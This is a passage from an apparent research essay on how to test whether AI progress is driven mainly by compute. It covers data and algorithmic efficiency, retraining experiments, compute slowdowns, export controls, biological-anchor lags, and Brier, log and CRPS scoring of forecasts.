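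A judge can deal with this by choosing a fixed baseline before the test, which should be a recent, fully documented open recipe stored with its data. When a new method appears, someone trains both the old and the new recipe at several sizes and publishes the gain at each level of compute, f(C), as a curve. A flat curve means the gain is due to the method alone, while a rising one means it is due to the method and compute jointly. In the second case, the judge should report it that way instead of dividing the credit between them.

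### Training data as a separate input

In most forecasts, "algorithmic progress" means any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that this label is misleading because much of that improvement comes from better data. Developers used to train on barely edited web pages. They now filter and rewrite the text, mix sources deliberately, and buy material that targets the skills they want.

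In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved results on ten fairly easy benchmarks as much as using 12 times the compute. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute.

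Together, the two changes improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. A forecaster who multiplied their separate gains, 12-fold and 3.7-fold, would get 44-fold, about three times the combined gain, so the gains overlap here too. Patel and Han call the effects "mostly independent" because adding them up explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but effects that add up in scores don't necessarily multiply in compute.

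Gundlach and colleagues found instead that architecture mattered most, but they trained every model on the same text and started from the LSTM. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the biggest architectural change came before the period they studied. Together, the studies suggest one large jump from a new design, followed by years in which public data improved faster than public recipes.

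Data quality also depends on the test. The Pile, a large collection of text, did worse in the experiment than an earlier, smaller dataset, probably because it included patents, legal opinions and computer code, while the benchmark questions were mostly about ordinary English prose. Careful filtering may also help large models less than small ones. Poor text does little harm to a large model, and a strict filter leaves so little text that the model has to be trained on it many times.

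Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, causes the worst accounting errors. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, which looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But training both models took 103% of the teacher's compute, so distillation didn't reduce the compute needed to reach that level for the first time. The log should always include the teacher and its compute.

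Reinforcement learning has created a market for another kind of data: tasks that experts write, together with a way to grade the answers. FLOP counts don't include spending on data. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these tasks, and Surge AI, which sells training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion.

| Kind of data | What to log | Efficiency estimates that include its effect |
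|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Unique tokens, and how often the model reads each | Mostly none, because reading more tokens counts as compute |
| Quality | Sources, filters, and results of training a standard small model on a sample | All those in the table of shares above |
| Synthetic data | Amount, which model wrote it, and the compute used | MIRI's, and partly those of Ho and colleagues |
| Distillation | The teacher model and its training compute | MIRI's; Ho and colleagues removed distilled models |
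| Paid expert tasks | Number of tasks, expert hours and spending | MIRI's, and partly those of Ho and colleagues |

A shortage of data can also limit what compute achieves. Under the Chinchilla rule, training tokens should grow with the square root of compute, so a run of 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times the largest known, would need about 45 times as many tokens. If developers can't find or generate them, they will reach the compute threshold with a model trained on too little data for its size, and a supporter of the claim may say the test was unfair. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a stronger objection, that AI systems will need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow rapid AI progress but not stop it. In a test with a five-year deadline, though,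 a delay of a few years could change the result. The written claim should say whether "enough compute" assumes enough data and, if so, how much of each kind.

### Direct and total effects of compute

Suppose the records were perfect. People could still disagree about compute's share, because compute affects capability in two ways. A bigger training run makes a better model with the same methods, and more compute also lets researchers run more experiments, which leads to better methods. Writing K for capability, C for compute and M for methods and data, the effect of extra compute is

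dK/dC = ∂K/∂C + (∂K/∂M × dM/dC)

The first term is the direct effect, with methods held fixed. Both terms together are the total effect.

The direct and total shares can differ a lot. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, the direct share is 59%. If half of the improvement in methods (on a log scale) would not have happened without the extra compute, the total share is 80%. Nobody has measured what proportion of the improvement depended on extra compute. A commenter in the forum discussion *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* thinks it is high. He thinks most of the clever inventions would never have appeared if computing had stayed expensive, because researchers find them by trial and error and would have run fewer trials.

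OpenAI's spending fits this view, since most of its research compute in 2024 did not go to final runs, but this shows only that the company thinks experiments are worth the money. Fewer experiments might have led to some of the same discoveries. Forethought argues that an invention whose advantage grows with compute is hard to notice in small experiments and obvious in large ones, so even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM today. But small experiments can also make an idea look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

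Causation also runs in the other direction. Companies buy more compute when their methods are working, so a breakthrough can cause a rise in compute. An analyst who sees compute and progress rise together and credits all the progress to compute will overestimate compute's total effect.

The scaling version of the fast-follow claim is that known methods are sufficient, so a test of it should use the direct effect. The test also needs a limit on how much methods can improve and still count as known. If methods improve threefold a year, they will be 243 times as efficient after a five-year lag, and at sixfold a year nearly 8,000 times. A machine built with such improved methods would be poor evidence that the methods known at the start had been enough. A supporter could agree to count a success for the scaling version only if the system's methods and data are worth no more than, say, a tenfold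 gain over the stored baseline at the same scale. Checking this requires somebody to train old recipes at large sizes, which is expensive but possible.

The search version of the claim is that abundant compute leads researchers to the missing methods, so testing it requires the total effect of compute, including the discoveries it produces. Supporters can count new methods in their favour, however different these are from earlier ones, but they have to show that compute produced them. The most useful evidence is the record of experiments. An important idea that came from a large programme of trials supports the search version, while one that came from theory or from a group with little compute supports the view that ideas are the bottleneck.

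### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that do research make this distinction even harder to draw, because compute then runs the researchers as well as their experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will use 35% of its compute for research experiments, 20% for generating synthetic data, and 5 to 10% for running the AI researchers themselves. For the scaling version, a method that an AI system invents after the clock starts is still a new method and counts towards the tenfold limit. For the search version, it is part of compute's total effect if the extra compute made the AI researcher possible.

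This research could also make past efficiency trends useless for prediction, because the estimate of a threefold annual gain comes from a period when people did nearly all the work. Economists measure the returns to research effort with a number r, defined so that doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, AI researchers could improve their own methods faster and faster without more compute. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI argues in its overview that these estimates are probably too high in one respect, because they attribute gains from larger training runs to research effort. Improvements in data might be easier to automate. As Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han, an AI system can filter a set of text in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best.

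A test should therefore record each year the share of research tasks that AI systems complete without human help, the compute used to run those systems, and a new estimate of the efficiency gain, made using the stored baseline. If the gain jumps from threefold to tenfold just as AI systems take over a large part of the work, supporters of the search version have good evidence that compute can be turned into ideas. If AI systems do most of the research and the gain stays at threefold, more research effort is not producing better methods any faster, and the short lag that the search version predicts becomes much less likely.

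## Studies and events that isolate the effect of compute

Even with good records of each input, it is uncertain how much of AI progress came from compute. Cases where compute changed but methods stayed the same can provide better evidence, as can cases where a law or construction delay cut one company's compute but not another's. Training experiments give the most control over the other inputs, and historical comparisons give the least.

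### One recipe at several sizes

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to see how much a model's time horizon grows when only compute increases. They used families because the models in each one share a recipe. The scaling version of the fast-follow claim predicts that horizons keep growing steadily with compute. If an idea is missing, the gains should shrink as the recipe nears its limits.

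Llama's horizons were measured on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and the other horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. The resulting 30 data points span a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. On a log-log plot, they lie close to parallel straight lines. Once each combination of family and benchmark has its own starting level, a single shared slope explains about 91% of the remaining variation (R-squared of 0.906).

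The lines flatten at the top, as the ideas view predicts, but unbalanced training explains some of the flattening. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the largest had less data per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the compute a well-balanced run would have needed to reach the same loss, and R-squared rose to 0.949. Unbalanced training may not explain all of the flattening, because a curve whose slope falls as compute grows fits even better, with an R-squared of 0.972.

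The shared slope is about 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or 2.8. A run of 10^30 FLOP would use 2,000 times the compute of the largest known run, which would multiply the horizon by about 32. Without any new methods, this would raise a model's horizon from 16 hours to about 500, or three months of full-time work. But a model that fails at half of its three-month projects would probably not pass the 50-occupation test.

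Two families are a small sample, and both are well below today's frontier. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) points out that the choice of measure also matters. Suppose every doubling of hardware added 20 IQ points. Returns would look modest on the IQ scale, but a machine 20 points above the smartest person might solve problems that thousands of scientists had failed to solve. Anyone judging the claim should therefore choose the measure before seeing whether the line bends.

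### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues also have a model of what happens when methods are free to improve. It concludes that horizons grow in proportion to the growth rate of compute, in four steps:

1. The horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A. If a 1% rise in A × C lengthens the horizon by γ%, then growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).
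2. Experiments improve the methods. With E for the compute spent on experiments, dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. Dividing by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β.
3. If A^β rises faster than E^λ, that ratio falls and progress slows. If it rises more slowly, progress speeds up. The two soon grow at the same rate, which means that growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.
4. If experiments and training runs keep constant shares of a laboratory's research compute, C and E both grow at the same rate g. Then growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

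Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With γ at 0.454, fivefold annual growth in compute would double the horizon about every six months, close to the seven months METR measured. If methods stopped improving, each doubling would take about 11 months. So about half of compute's effect in this model is direct, and the other half comes from the better methods that experiments produce.

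The second step assumes that experimental compute is the only input to better methods, so that extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing. This assumption decides the result, and it rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable. When they also include human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown about 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But this test doesn't cover a laboratory that can run thousands of AI researchers.

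The historical data can't confirm the model either. Two quantities that both grow steadily will look proportional, so the number of AI researchers or total investment might fit AI progress as well as compute does. To show that compute is the cause, researchers have to change it deliberately or wait until its growth rate changes.

### Retraining an old recipe

A judge could change compute deliberately by training an old recipe at sizes its developers never tried. For example, the judge could train both a documented open recipe from 2023 and the stored baseline from 2026 with 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Every model would get enough text for its size and the same short post-training. Without the post-training, a 2023 model might fail METR's tasks just because it had never learned to use the tools.

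Suppose a rented Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. A dollar then buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, so the four runs would cost about $15 million per recipe, with nine-tenths of that going to the largest run. The full experiment would cost about $31 million, plus staff and testing. Adding a run at 10^26 FLOP for each recipe would cost another $280 million.

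If the slope of 0.454 holds, the largest model's horizon should be 23 times the smallest's. If each measured horizon has a standard error of about 40%, the four runs would give the slope to about ±0.07. That is accurate enough to distinguish a slope of 0.45 from one of 0.25, which would make the horizon grow less than sixfold.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Both lines stay straight, with slopes near 0.45 | Known methods still benefit from compute, as the scaling version predicts |
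| Both lines bend, although the models had enough data | Known methods are running out, as the ideas view predicts |
| The 2023 line bends and the 2026 line doesn't | New methods were needed to keep compute useful, so it matters how researchers found them |
| Both lines are straight, but the 2026 line is steeper | The new methods make extra compute more valuable, so neither deserves all the credit |

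The experiment is better at refuting the scaling version than at confirming it. A bend at 10^25 FLOP would be serious evidence against reaching human level at 10^30 with the same methods, but a straight line to 10^25 would still leave five powers of ten to extrapolate. The designer also has to say where the extra text comes from. If the 2023 collection runs out and the judge adds newer, cleaner text, the larger models will have better data as well as more compute.

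### When compute growth slows

A slowdown in compute growth would test the link between compute and progress at the frontier, where experiments are too expensive. If compute drives progress, as in both the scaling and search versions of the claim, horizons should grow more slowly soon after compute does. If ideas determine the rate of progress, horizons should keep growing at about the old rate, as long as laboratories keep their researchers.

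Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's September 2025 projections of its own compute spending to forecast when AI will reach a one-month horizon. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. In their forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it does so seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because AI systems reach a given task length later at that success rate, so more of the wait falls in the period of slower compute growth.

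Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. When the slope was allowed to fall as compute grew, the 50% horizon reached one week seven years late instead of two. These milestones are well short of human-level AI because, as METR (2026) cautions, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of at least 98%.

The 2033 date depends on a spending plan that OpenAI has already changed. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) describes an increase in the company's projection for 2030. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports an even higher figure from a July presentation to investors. A judge should therefore score the model's rule instead of its date, by recording the compute that laboratories use and calculating the horizon it implies. Whitfill and colleagues provide a web app for this calculation.

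For example, suppose compute growth falls from fivefold a year to 2.3-fold, the growth rate of the world's AI computing capacity. On a log scale, that is about half the old rate, so a seven-month doubling time should lengthen to about 13.5 months. Horizons would then be a third as long as on the old trend after two years, and a tenth as long after four. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spanned a factor of 12, so the judge would need several models and longer tasks to detect the difference within two years.

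It isn't clear that a slowdown is coming. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports that Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, which would be about 60% above the four companies' plans for 2026. If a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, the compute they add would grow 2.2-fold instead of 2.6-fold. Under the model, horizon growth would be only about 15% slower, a difference too small to detect.

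OpenAI's signed contracts imply a much sharper slowdown. The research firm Bernstein estimates that spending under them will peak at $184 billion in 2031, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Spending would then grow 30% a year from about $50 billion in 2026, after a year in which the budget roughly tripled. On the same assumption about prices, the model predicts that OpenAI's horizons would grow less than half as fast. But the company may sign more contracts, and Bernstein notes that delays and cancellations could reduce the total.

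The cause of a slowdown in compute purchases matters as much as its size, since companies may buy less compute because their models have stopped improving. In late 2026 it was hard to tell what kind of slowdown might be starting. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, one executive said prices for multi-year rentals had fallen 30 to 40% within weeks. But several price indices stayed fairly stable, and World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* suggests that some companies may have rented more than they needed while others still wanted chips.

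Construction delays make better tests because they have little to do with how well the models work. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, according to udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). A 10% shortfall in one quarter is too small to visibly affect horizons, but a year's delay at a major laboratory could be large enough.

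Two other changes could be mistaken for the effect of a slowdown in compute growth. First, laboratories have been using a growing share of their training compute for reinforcement learning. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that this shift may explain the recent acceleration in METR's trend, and that it would be a one-off gain of less than a year of progress. If that gain ended just as compute growth slowed, the effects of both would be attributed to compute. Second, spending figures include chips that serve customers. A company could double its capacity and still have less compute for research, so the judge needs separate entries for experiments, training and inference.

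### Laboratories with unequal compute

Laboratories also differ in how much compute they have. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A laboratory with equally good methods and a tenth of the leader's compute should then be ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years behind, or about ten months. If the fast-follow claim is right, the lag between laboratories should increase with the compute gap. If the ideas view is right, the relationship should be looser, because a laboratory with better methods can match or overtake one with more compute, as OpenAI did when GPT-5 matched Grok 4.

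Open-weight models provide many such comparisons, since their developers often have less compute than the leading closed laboratories and usually disclose more about training. For each open model, the judge would find when a closed model first reached the same score, then compare the open model's lag with the gap in compute between the two. The index of many benchmarks would be the easiest measure to use, because few open models have a METR horizon.

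Copying makes these lags hard to interpret because it lets followers catch up with less compute. Under MIRI's median estimate, the compute needed to repeat a result falls 16-fold a year. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be only about six months behind. A laboratory that had a quarter of the leader's compute and copied nothing would also be about six months behind. Without knowing how much the follower copied, the judge can't infer the effect of compute from the lag.

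The compute used to train a distilled model also excludes the compute used to train its teacher. Because a distilled model may match its teacher on familiar tasks but do worse on new ones, the judge should compare laboratories on sealed tasks. Recording which laboratory reached each level first also helps, because that laboratory had no model at that level to distil.

Export controls are more useful because a government decides whose compute changes and when. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency responsible for export controls, extended its restrictions on advanced chips to remote access through data centres in other countries (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to any data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country (Katten, *Commerce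 Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). That is the capacity of about 750 H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Those chips would perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% of their peak, a fiftieth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Someone testing the claim could measure the lag between Chinese and American models for two years before and after the rule. If compute drives progress, the lag should grow. If ideas matter more, it should stay about the same, or shrink if scarcity pushes Chinese researchers towards more efficient methods.

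The effect may be too small to see. If the rule halved Chinese laboratories' compute and changed nothing else, they would fall only about three months further behind. A 90% cut would add ten months. The real cut could be much smaller than the rule suggests, because companies can stockpile chips, obtain licences, smuggle, or buy from Chinese manufacturers. Copying American models would also hide part of the effect. An unchanged lag would therefore count against the claim only if the judge could show that Chinese laboratories had lost compute.

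### Lags in vision, speech and Go

Historical comparisons cover more cases but don't control for methods. A 2022 forum post lists eight brains or brain regions alongside nine neural networks and argues that the intelligence of the best systems is proportional to the compute used in training. The post estimates an animal's training compute by multiplying its number of synapses by their signalling rate and by the time the animal takes to mature. A honey bee has about 10^9 synapses signalling up to 100 times a second and matures in about 10^6 seconds, which gives 10^17 operations. The same method gives 2 × 10^21 for a cat, 2 × 10^22 for a raven and 10^25 for a person.

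The rule implies that machines match an animal at about the time a training run uses as much computation as the animal does in its lifetime. The post dates this to 2012 to 2016 for honey bees, 2016 to 2024 for ravens and 2026 to 2032 for people, and gives a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. It accepts that new algorithms may be necessary but argues that "ideas are cheap, hardware is not", so this is the search version of the claim.

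The post compares each network with a brain that used similar compute, which can't reveal a lag. To find one, a judge needs the date when developers could first afford a run of that size. These rough lags use the post's compute estimates:

| Ability | Compute of the matching brain or region | First training run of that size | When a machine matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey-level vision | 10^21 | About 2016 | 2021 (OpenAI's CLIP) | 5 years |
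| Transcribing speech | 10^24 (human language areas) | About 2022 | 2015 (Baidu's Deep Speech 2, on some recordings) | −7 years |
| Professional Go | 10^25 (whole human brain) | 2023 | 2016 (AlphaGo) | −7 years |

If brain-level compute were a good guide to when AI reaches human-level performance, the lags between the two should be short and similar, but they range from five years after the compute arrived to seven years before. AlphaGo used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a 20,000th of a human lifetime's computation. A defender of the claim can correctly reply that playing Go uses only part of a brain for part of a life. But the lag then depends on how much of the brain is counted, and a different choice can change it by years.

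The lag also depends on which test is used to decide that machines match people. By about 2015, networks had beaten people at labelling photographs on ImageNet, a standard test. By that measure, machine vision reached human level a year before the compute did. Later studies found that those networks relied on fragile cues and made mistakes that people wouldn't, so the post uses CLIP instead.

Whole animals are harder to judge. The post places VPT, an OpenAI system that plays Minecraft, at about the level of a cat or somewhat above. A commenter who helped run a Minecraft competition placed it well below a cat, because real surroundings are far more varied than a game. The author replied that a cat couldn't learn to craft diamond tools even if its brain controlled the game directly, and that VPT's method could probably learn to play a realistic cat simulator. Nobody had tried either experiment,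 so both were relying on intuition. The post's figure also leaves out the computation evolution did over millions of years to shape the reflexes cats are born with.

As with insects, nobody has an agreed test of "dog-level" ability. It would be better to list a dozen things dogs do, such as finding a hidden object or learning a new command from a few examples, and date each one separately. Issawiki points out that the lags might shrink as researchers get better at their work, in which case a forecaster should extrapolate the pattern instead of using the average. Extrapolating would take many more than three dated cases.

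The other weakness is the choice of cases, which the author picked "semi-randomly". All nine networks were successes, and the post explains exceptions case by case. Long-finned pilot whales have about twice as many cortical neurons as people, and the post attributes their lack of technology to faster maturation and a poorer learning environment. Computers mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum performed the equivalent of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 5,000 times the human figure, and learned nothing. The post itself gives this example, which doesn't contradict its rule because the rule covers only "sufficiently flexible and efficient" learning systems. But if people judge a system's flexibility by whether it succeeded, no failure can count against the rule.

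A fairer study would draw perhaps 30 tasks at random from a list made in advance. One group would estimate the compute threshold for each task, and another, without seeing those estimates, would date when machines matched people or animals. The sample must include tasks that machines still can't do, because leaving them out makes the lag look shorter. Suppose machines matched three abilities one, three and five years after compute reached the threshold, and still haven't matched two others after 10 and 15 years. The average lag among the successes is three years, but the median for all five abilities is five.

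## Scoring predictions made over short periods

Human-level AI may not arrive during the test, but training compute and benchmark scores change every year. Supporters and opponents of the claim can forecast those changes, and a judge can score the forecasts long before human-level AI arrives. The scores are evidence about the claim only if the forecasting questions follow from it, so the test designer should write the questions before anyone makes a forecast.

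### Questions that resolve in one to three years

| Kind of question | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Will Epoch AI's central estimate for any model reach 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028? | Whether compute grows as fast as the supporter expects |
| Benchmark level | Will any system complete half of the sealed month-long tasks by the end of 2028? | Whether AI is approaching the end event |
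| Conditional | If someone trains the stored baseline recipe with 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, will its time horizon be at least double that of the 10^24 version? | Whether compute produces the improvement |

The conditional question is the closest to the claim. Whitfill and colleagues' slope implies that ten times the compute should multiply the horizon by 2.8. A supporter of the scaling version should therefore be confident of a yes, while someone who thinks the recipe is near its limits should expect a no. The judge can also make the condition true by paying for the run.

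When a prediction is conditional on a frontier training run, whether the condition is met depends on what companies do. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence on whether scaling is enough to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, particularly from how well the resulting models handle unfamiliar problems. A designer could ask, "If a developer spends $10 billion on one run by the end of 2028, will the model solve at least 60% of that year's sealed puzzles?"

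Only some near-term questions help answer the long-term one. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts to build simplified networks of questions whose answers would be informative about a distant outcome. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes four of the resulting indicators, each paired with a question about whether AI will nearly wipe out humanity before 2100. The same method works here. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI by 2036 a 40% chance if an indicator resolves yes and a 10% chance if it resolves no. That indicator is worth including, but one for which the two answers were 26% and 24% would not be.

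Comparing these pairs also shows where two camps disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute made such a comparison with 22 people who held opposing views, and summarised it in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. A forum post, *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, suggests going further and filling in another person's network with one's own probabilities. If a supporter and a rival do this and differ on only one link, most of the questions should be about that link.

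### When the condition fails

If nobody meets the condition by the deadline, the judge should void the question and leave it out of everyone's average. Treating it as a "no" would penalise people who may have been right about what the compute would do. Voiding it means a forecast counts only if the condition is met, so a forecaster's best answer is the probability they really assign to a "yes" in that case.

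Voiding questions whose condition isn't met would let a supporter make bold claims about amounts of compute that nobody will reach, and never get a bad score. To prevent this, everyone should also forecast whether each condition will be met, which the judge can always score. The designer should set several conditions, such as 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP, so that at least one is likely to be met, and publish the number of voided questions.

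Another option is to ask for the probability of every combination. A supporter who gives 70% to the compute arriving, 80% to the result if it does and 20% if it doesn't is really making four forecasts:

| | Result | No result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute arrives | 56% | 14% |
| Compute doesn't arrive | 6% | 24% |

One of the four outcomes always happens, so every prediction can be scored. But if the compute never arrives, the score mostly reflects how well people predicted chip purchases, and the link between compute and ability remains untested. The judge should therefore report the conditional score separately whenever there is one.

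Sometimes nobody outside the company can tell whether the condition was met. Costa argues that missing compute figures aren't a random sample, because disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open. If companies are most secretive about their best models, voiding the questions with missing figures would remove the ones that supporters of the claim were most likely to win. Using a fallback measure, such as data-centre capacity, is better than voiding them.

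Even a correct conditional forecast doesn't prove that compute caused the result, unless the judge controls the condition, as in the retraining experiment.

### Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

(f − x)²

where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both. Suppose two forecasters give a 60% and a 10% chance that human-level AI will arrive within five years:

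| Forecast | Brier, no arrival | Brier, arrival | Log, no arrival | Log, arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Neither outcome would prove that one forecaster was better, because both considered either outcome possible. Over many such questions, the first forecaster would have the better Brier score if the events happened more than 35% of the time, and the second would if they happened less often than that.

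Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if a forecaster's expected score is best when they report what they believe, and worse for any other report. For the Brier score this is easy to check. If the forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected score is

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when f = q.

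Simpler rules can fail this requirement. Leutbecher (2016), in *Ensemble Verification II*, a training course on weather forecasting, gives the example of scoring by the distance between the forecast f and the outcome x, where lower scores are better. If an event has a 40% chance, an honest forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.48 and a forecast of zero has 0.40, so a forecaster would do better by calling the event impossible. Under the Brier score, the honest forecast does better, with an expected score of 0.24 compared with 0.40 for the forecast of zero.

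The most useful questions are those on which the camps' forecasts differ most. If one of two forecasters has the right probability, their expected Brier scores differ by the square of the gap between their forecasts. The expected difference is therefore 64 times as large when the camps forecast 80% and 40% as when they forecast 80% and 75%.

The Brier and log scores differ most for extreme forecasts. If an event happens, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.1% get nearly equal Brier scores, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecast of zero would get an infinite log score, so the judge needs to set a minimum probability. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, replaced forecasts of 0 with 1% before calculating log scores. They did this often, because their answer scale had steps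 of 10 percentage points and 65% of answers were zero. A test of the fast-follow claim should accept any forecast from 0.1% to 99.9%. The log score suits forecasts of the arrival of human-level AI, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters, and the Brier score is good enough for ordinary benchmark questions.

### Dates and quantities

For a date or a quantity, a forecaster should give a whole distribution, and the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

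CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ y)]² dz

Here y is the actual value, F(z) is the forecast probability that the value is z or less, and 1(z ≥ y) equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes the score as strictly proper and credits it to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler. In effect, the score adds up the Brier scores for every possible cut-off. If a forecast gives a single date with certainty, its score equals its error, so a forecast of 2030 for an event in 2033 scores three years. Compute forecasts should use the logarithm of FLOP, because otherwise a miss at the top of the range would outweigh everything else.

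If the event hasn't happened by the cut-off, a judge can still score the forecast. The log score uses the probability that the forecaster placed beyond the cut-off c:

score = −ln(1 − F(c))

The fast-follow forecast given earlier as an illustration put 80% on arrival within five years, so 20% lay beyond. Its rival had 85% beyond. For the ranked probability score, the judge adds up the Brier scores for "by the end of year one", "by the end of year two" and so on up to the cut-off. Taking 70% and 12% as the two forecasts for year four, which the earlier table skipped, the results are:

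| What happens | Score | Fast-follow | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival within five years | Log | 1.61 | 0.16 |
| | Ranked probability | 1.69 | 0.05 |
| Arrival in year three | Log | 1.61 | 3.51 |
| | Ranked probability | 0.49 | 2.33 |

The fast-follow forecast gave 20% to arrival in the third year and 20% to arrival after the fifth, so it gets the same log score in either case. That score matters only in comparison with the rival forecast's. The ranked probability score also gives credit for probability placed close to the actual year, and the fast-follow forecast put most of its probability in the years around the third.

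A judge can publish the log score every year without counting anything twice. If five years pass without human-level AI, the fast-follow forecast receives yearly penalties of 0.22, 0.29, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.41, which total 1.61 before rounding. At that point, the judge still can't distinguish someone who expected human-level AI in year six from someone who expected it never to arrive. Tetlock and colleagues recommend asking first whether the event will ever happen, and then, assuming it does, by what dates it will be 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% likely to have happened.

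Until the event happens, partial scores favour whoever gave it the lower probability. In 1997, forecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. For the first ten years, specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average of 5% and the other forecasters gave 13%. No such attack occurred, so on the 10- and 25-year questions the specialists had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.01 and the others 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war before 2007 would have given the specialists a score of 0.85 and the others 0.73. The 100-year question stays open until 2097.

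### Why 20 questions may count as two

If AI progresses faster than expected, it will probably beat expectations on many benchmarks at once. A forecaster who expected fast progress then looks right 20 times for what may be a single reason. If every pair of questions has correlation ρ, n questions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.5, that is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, since the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.

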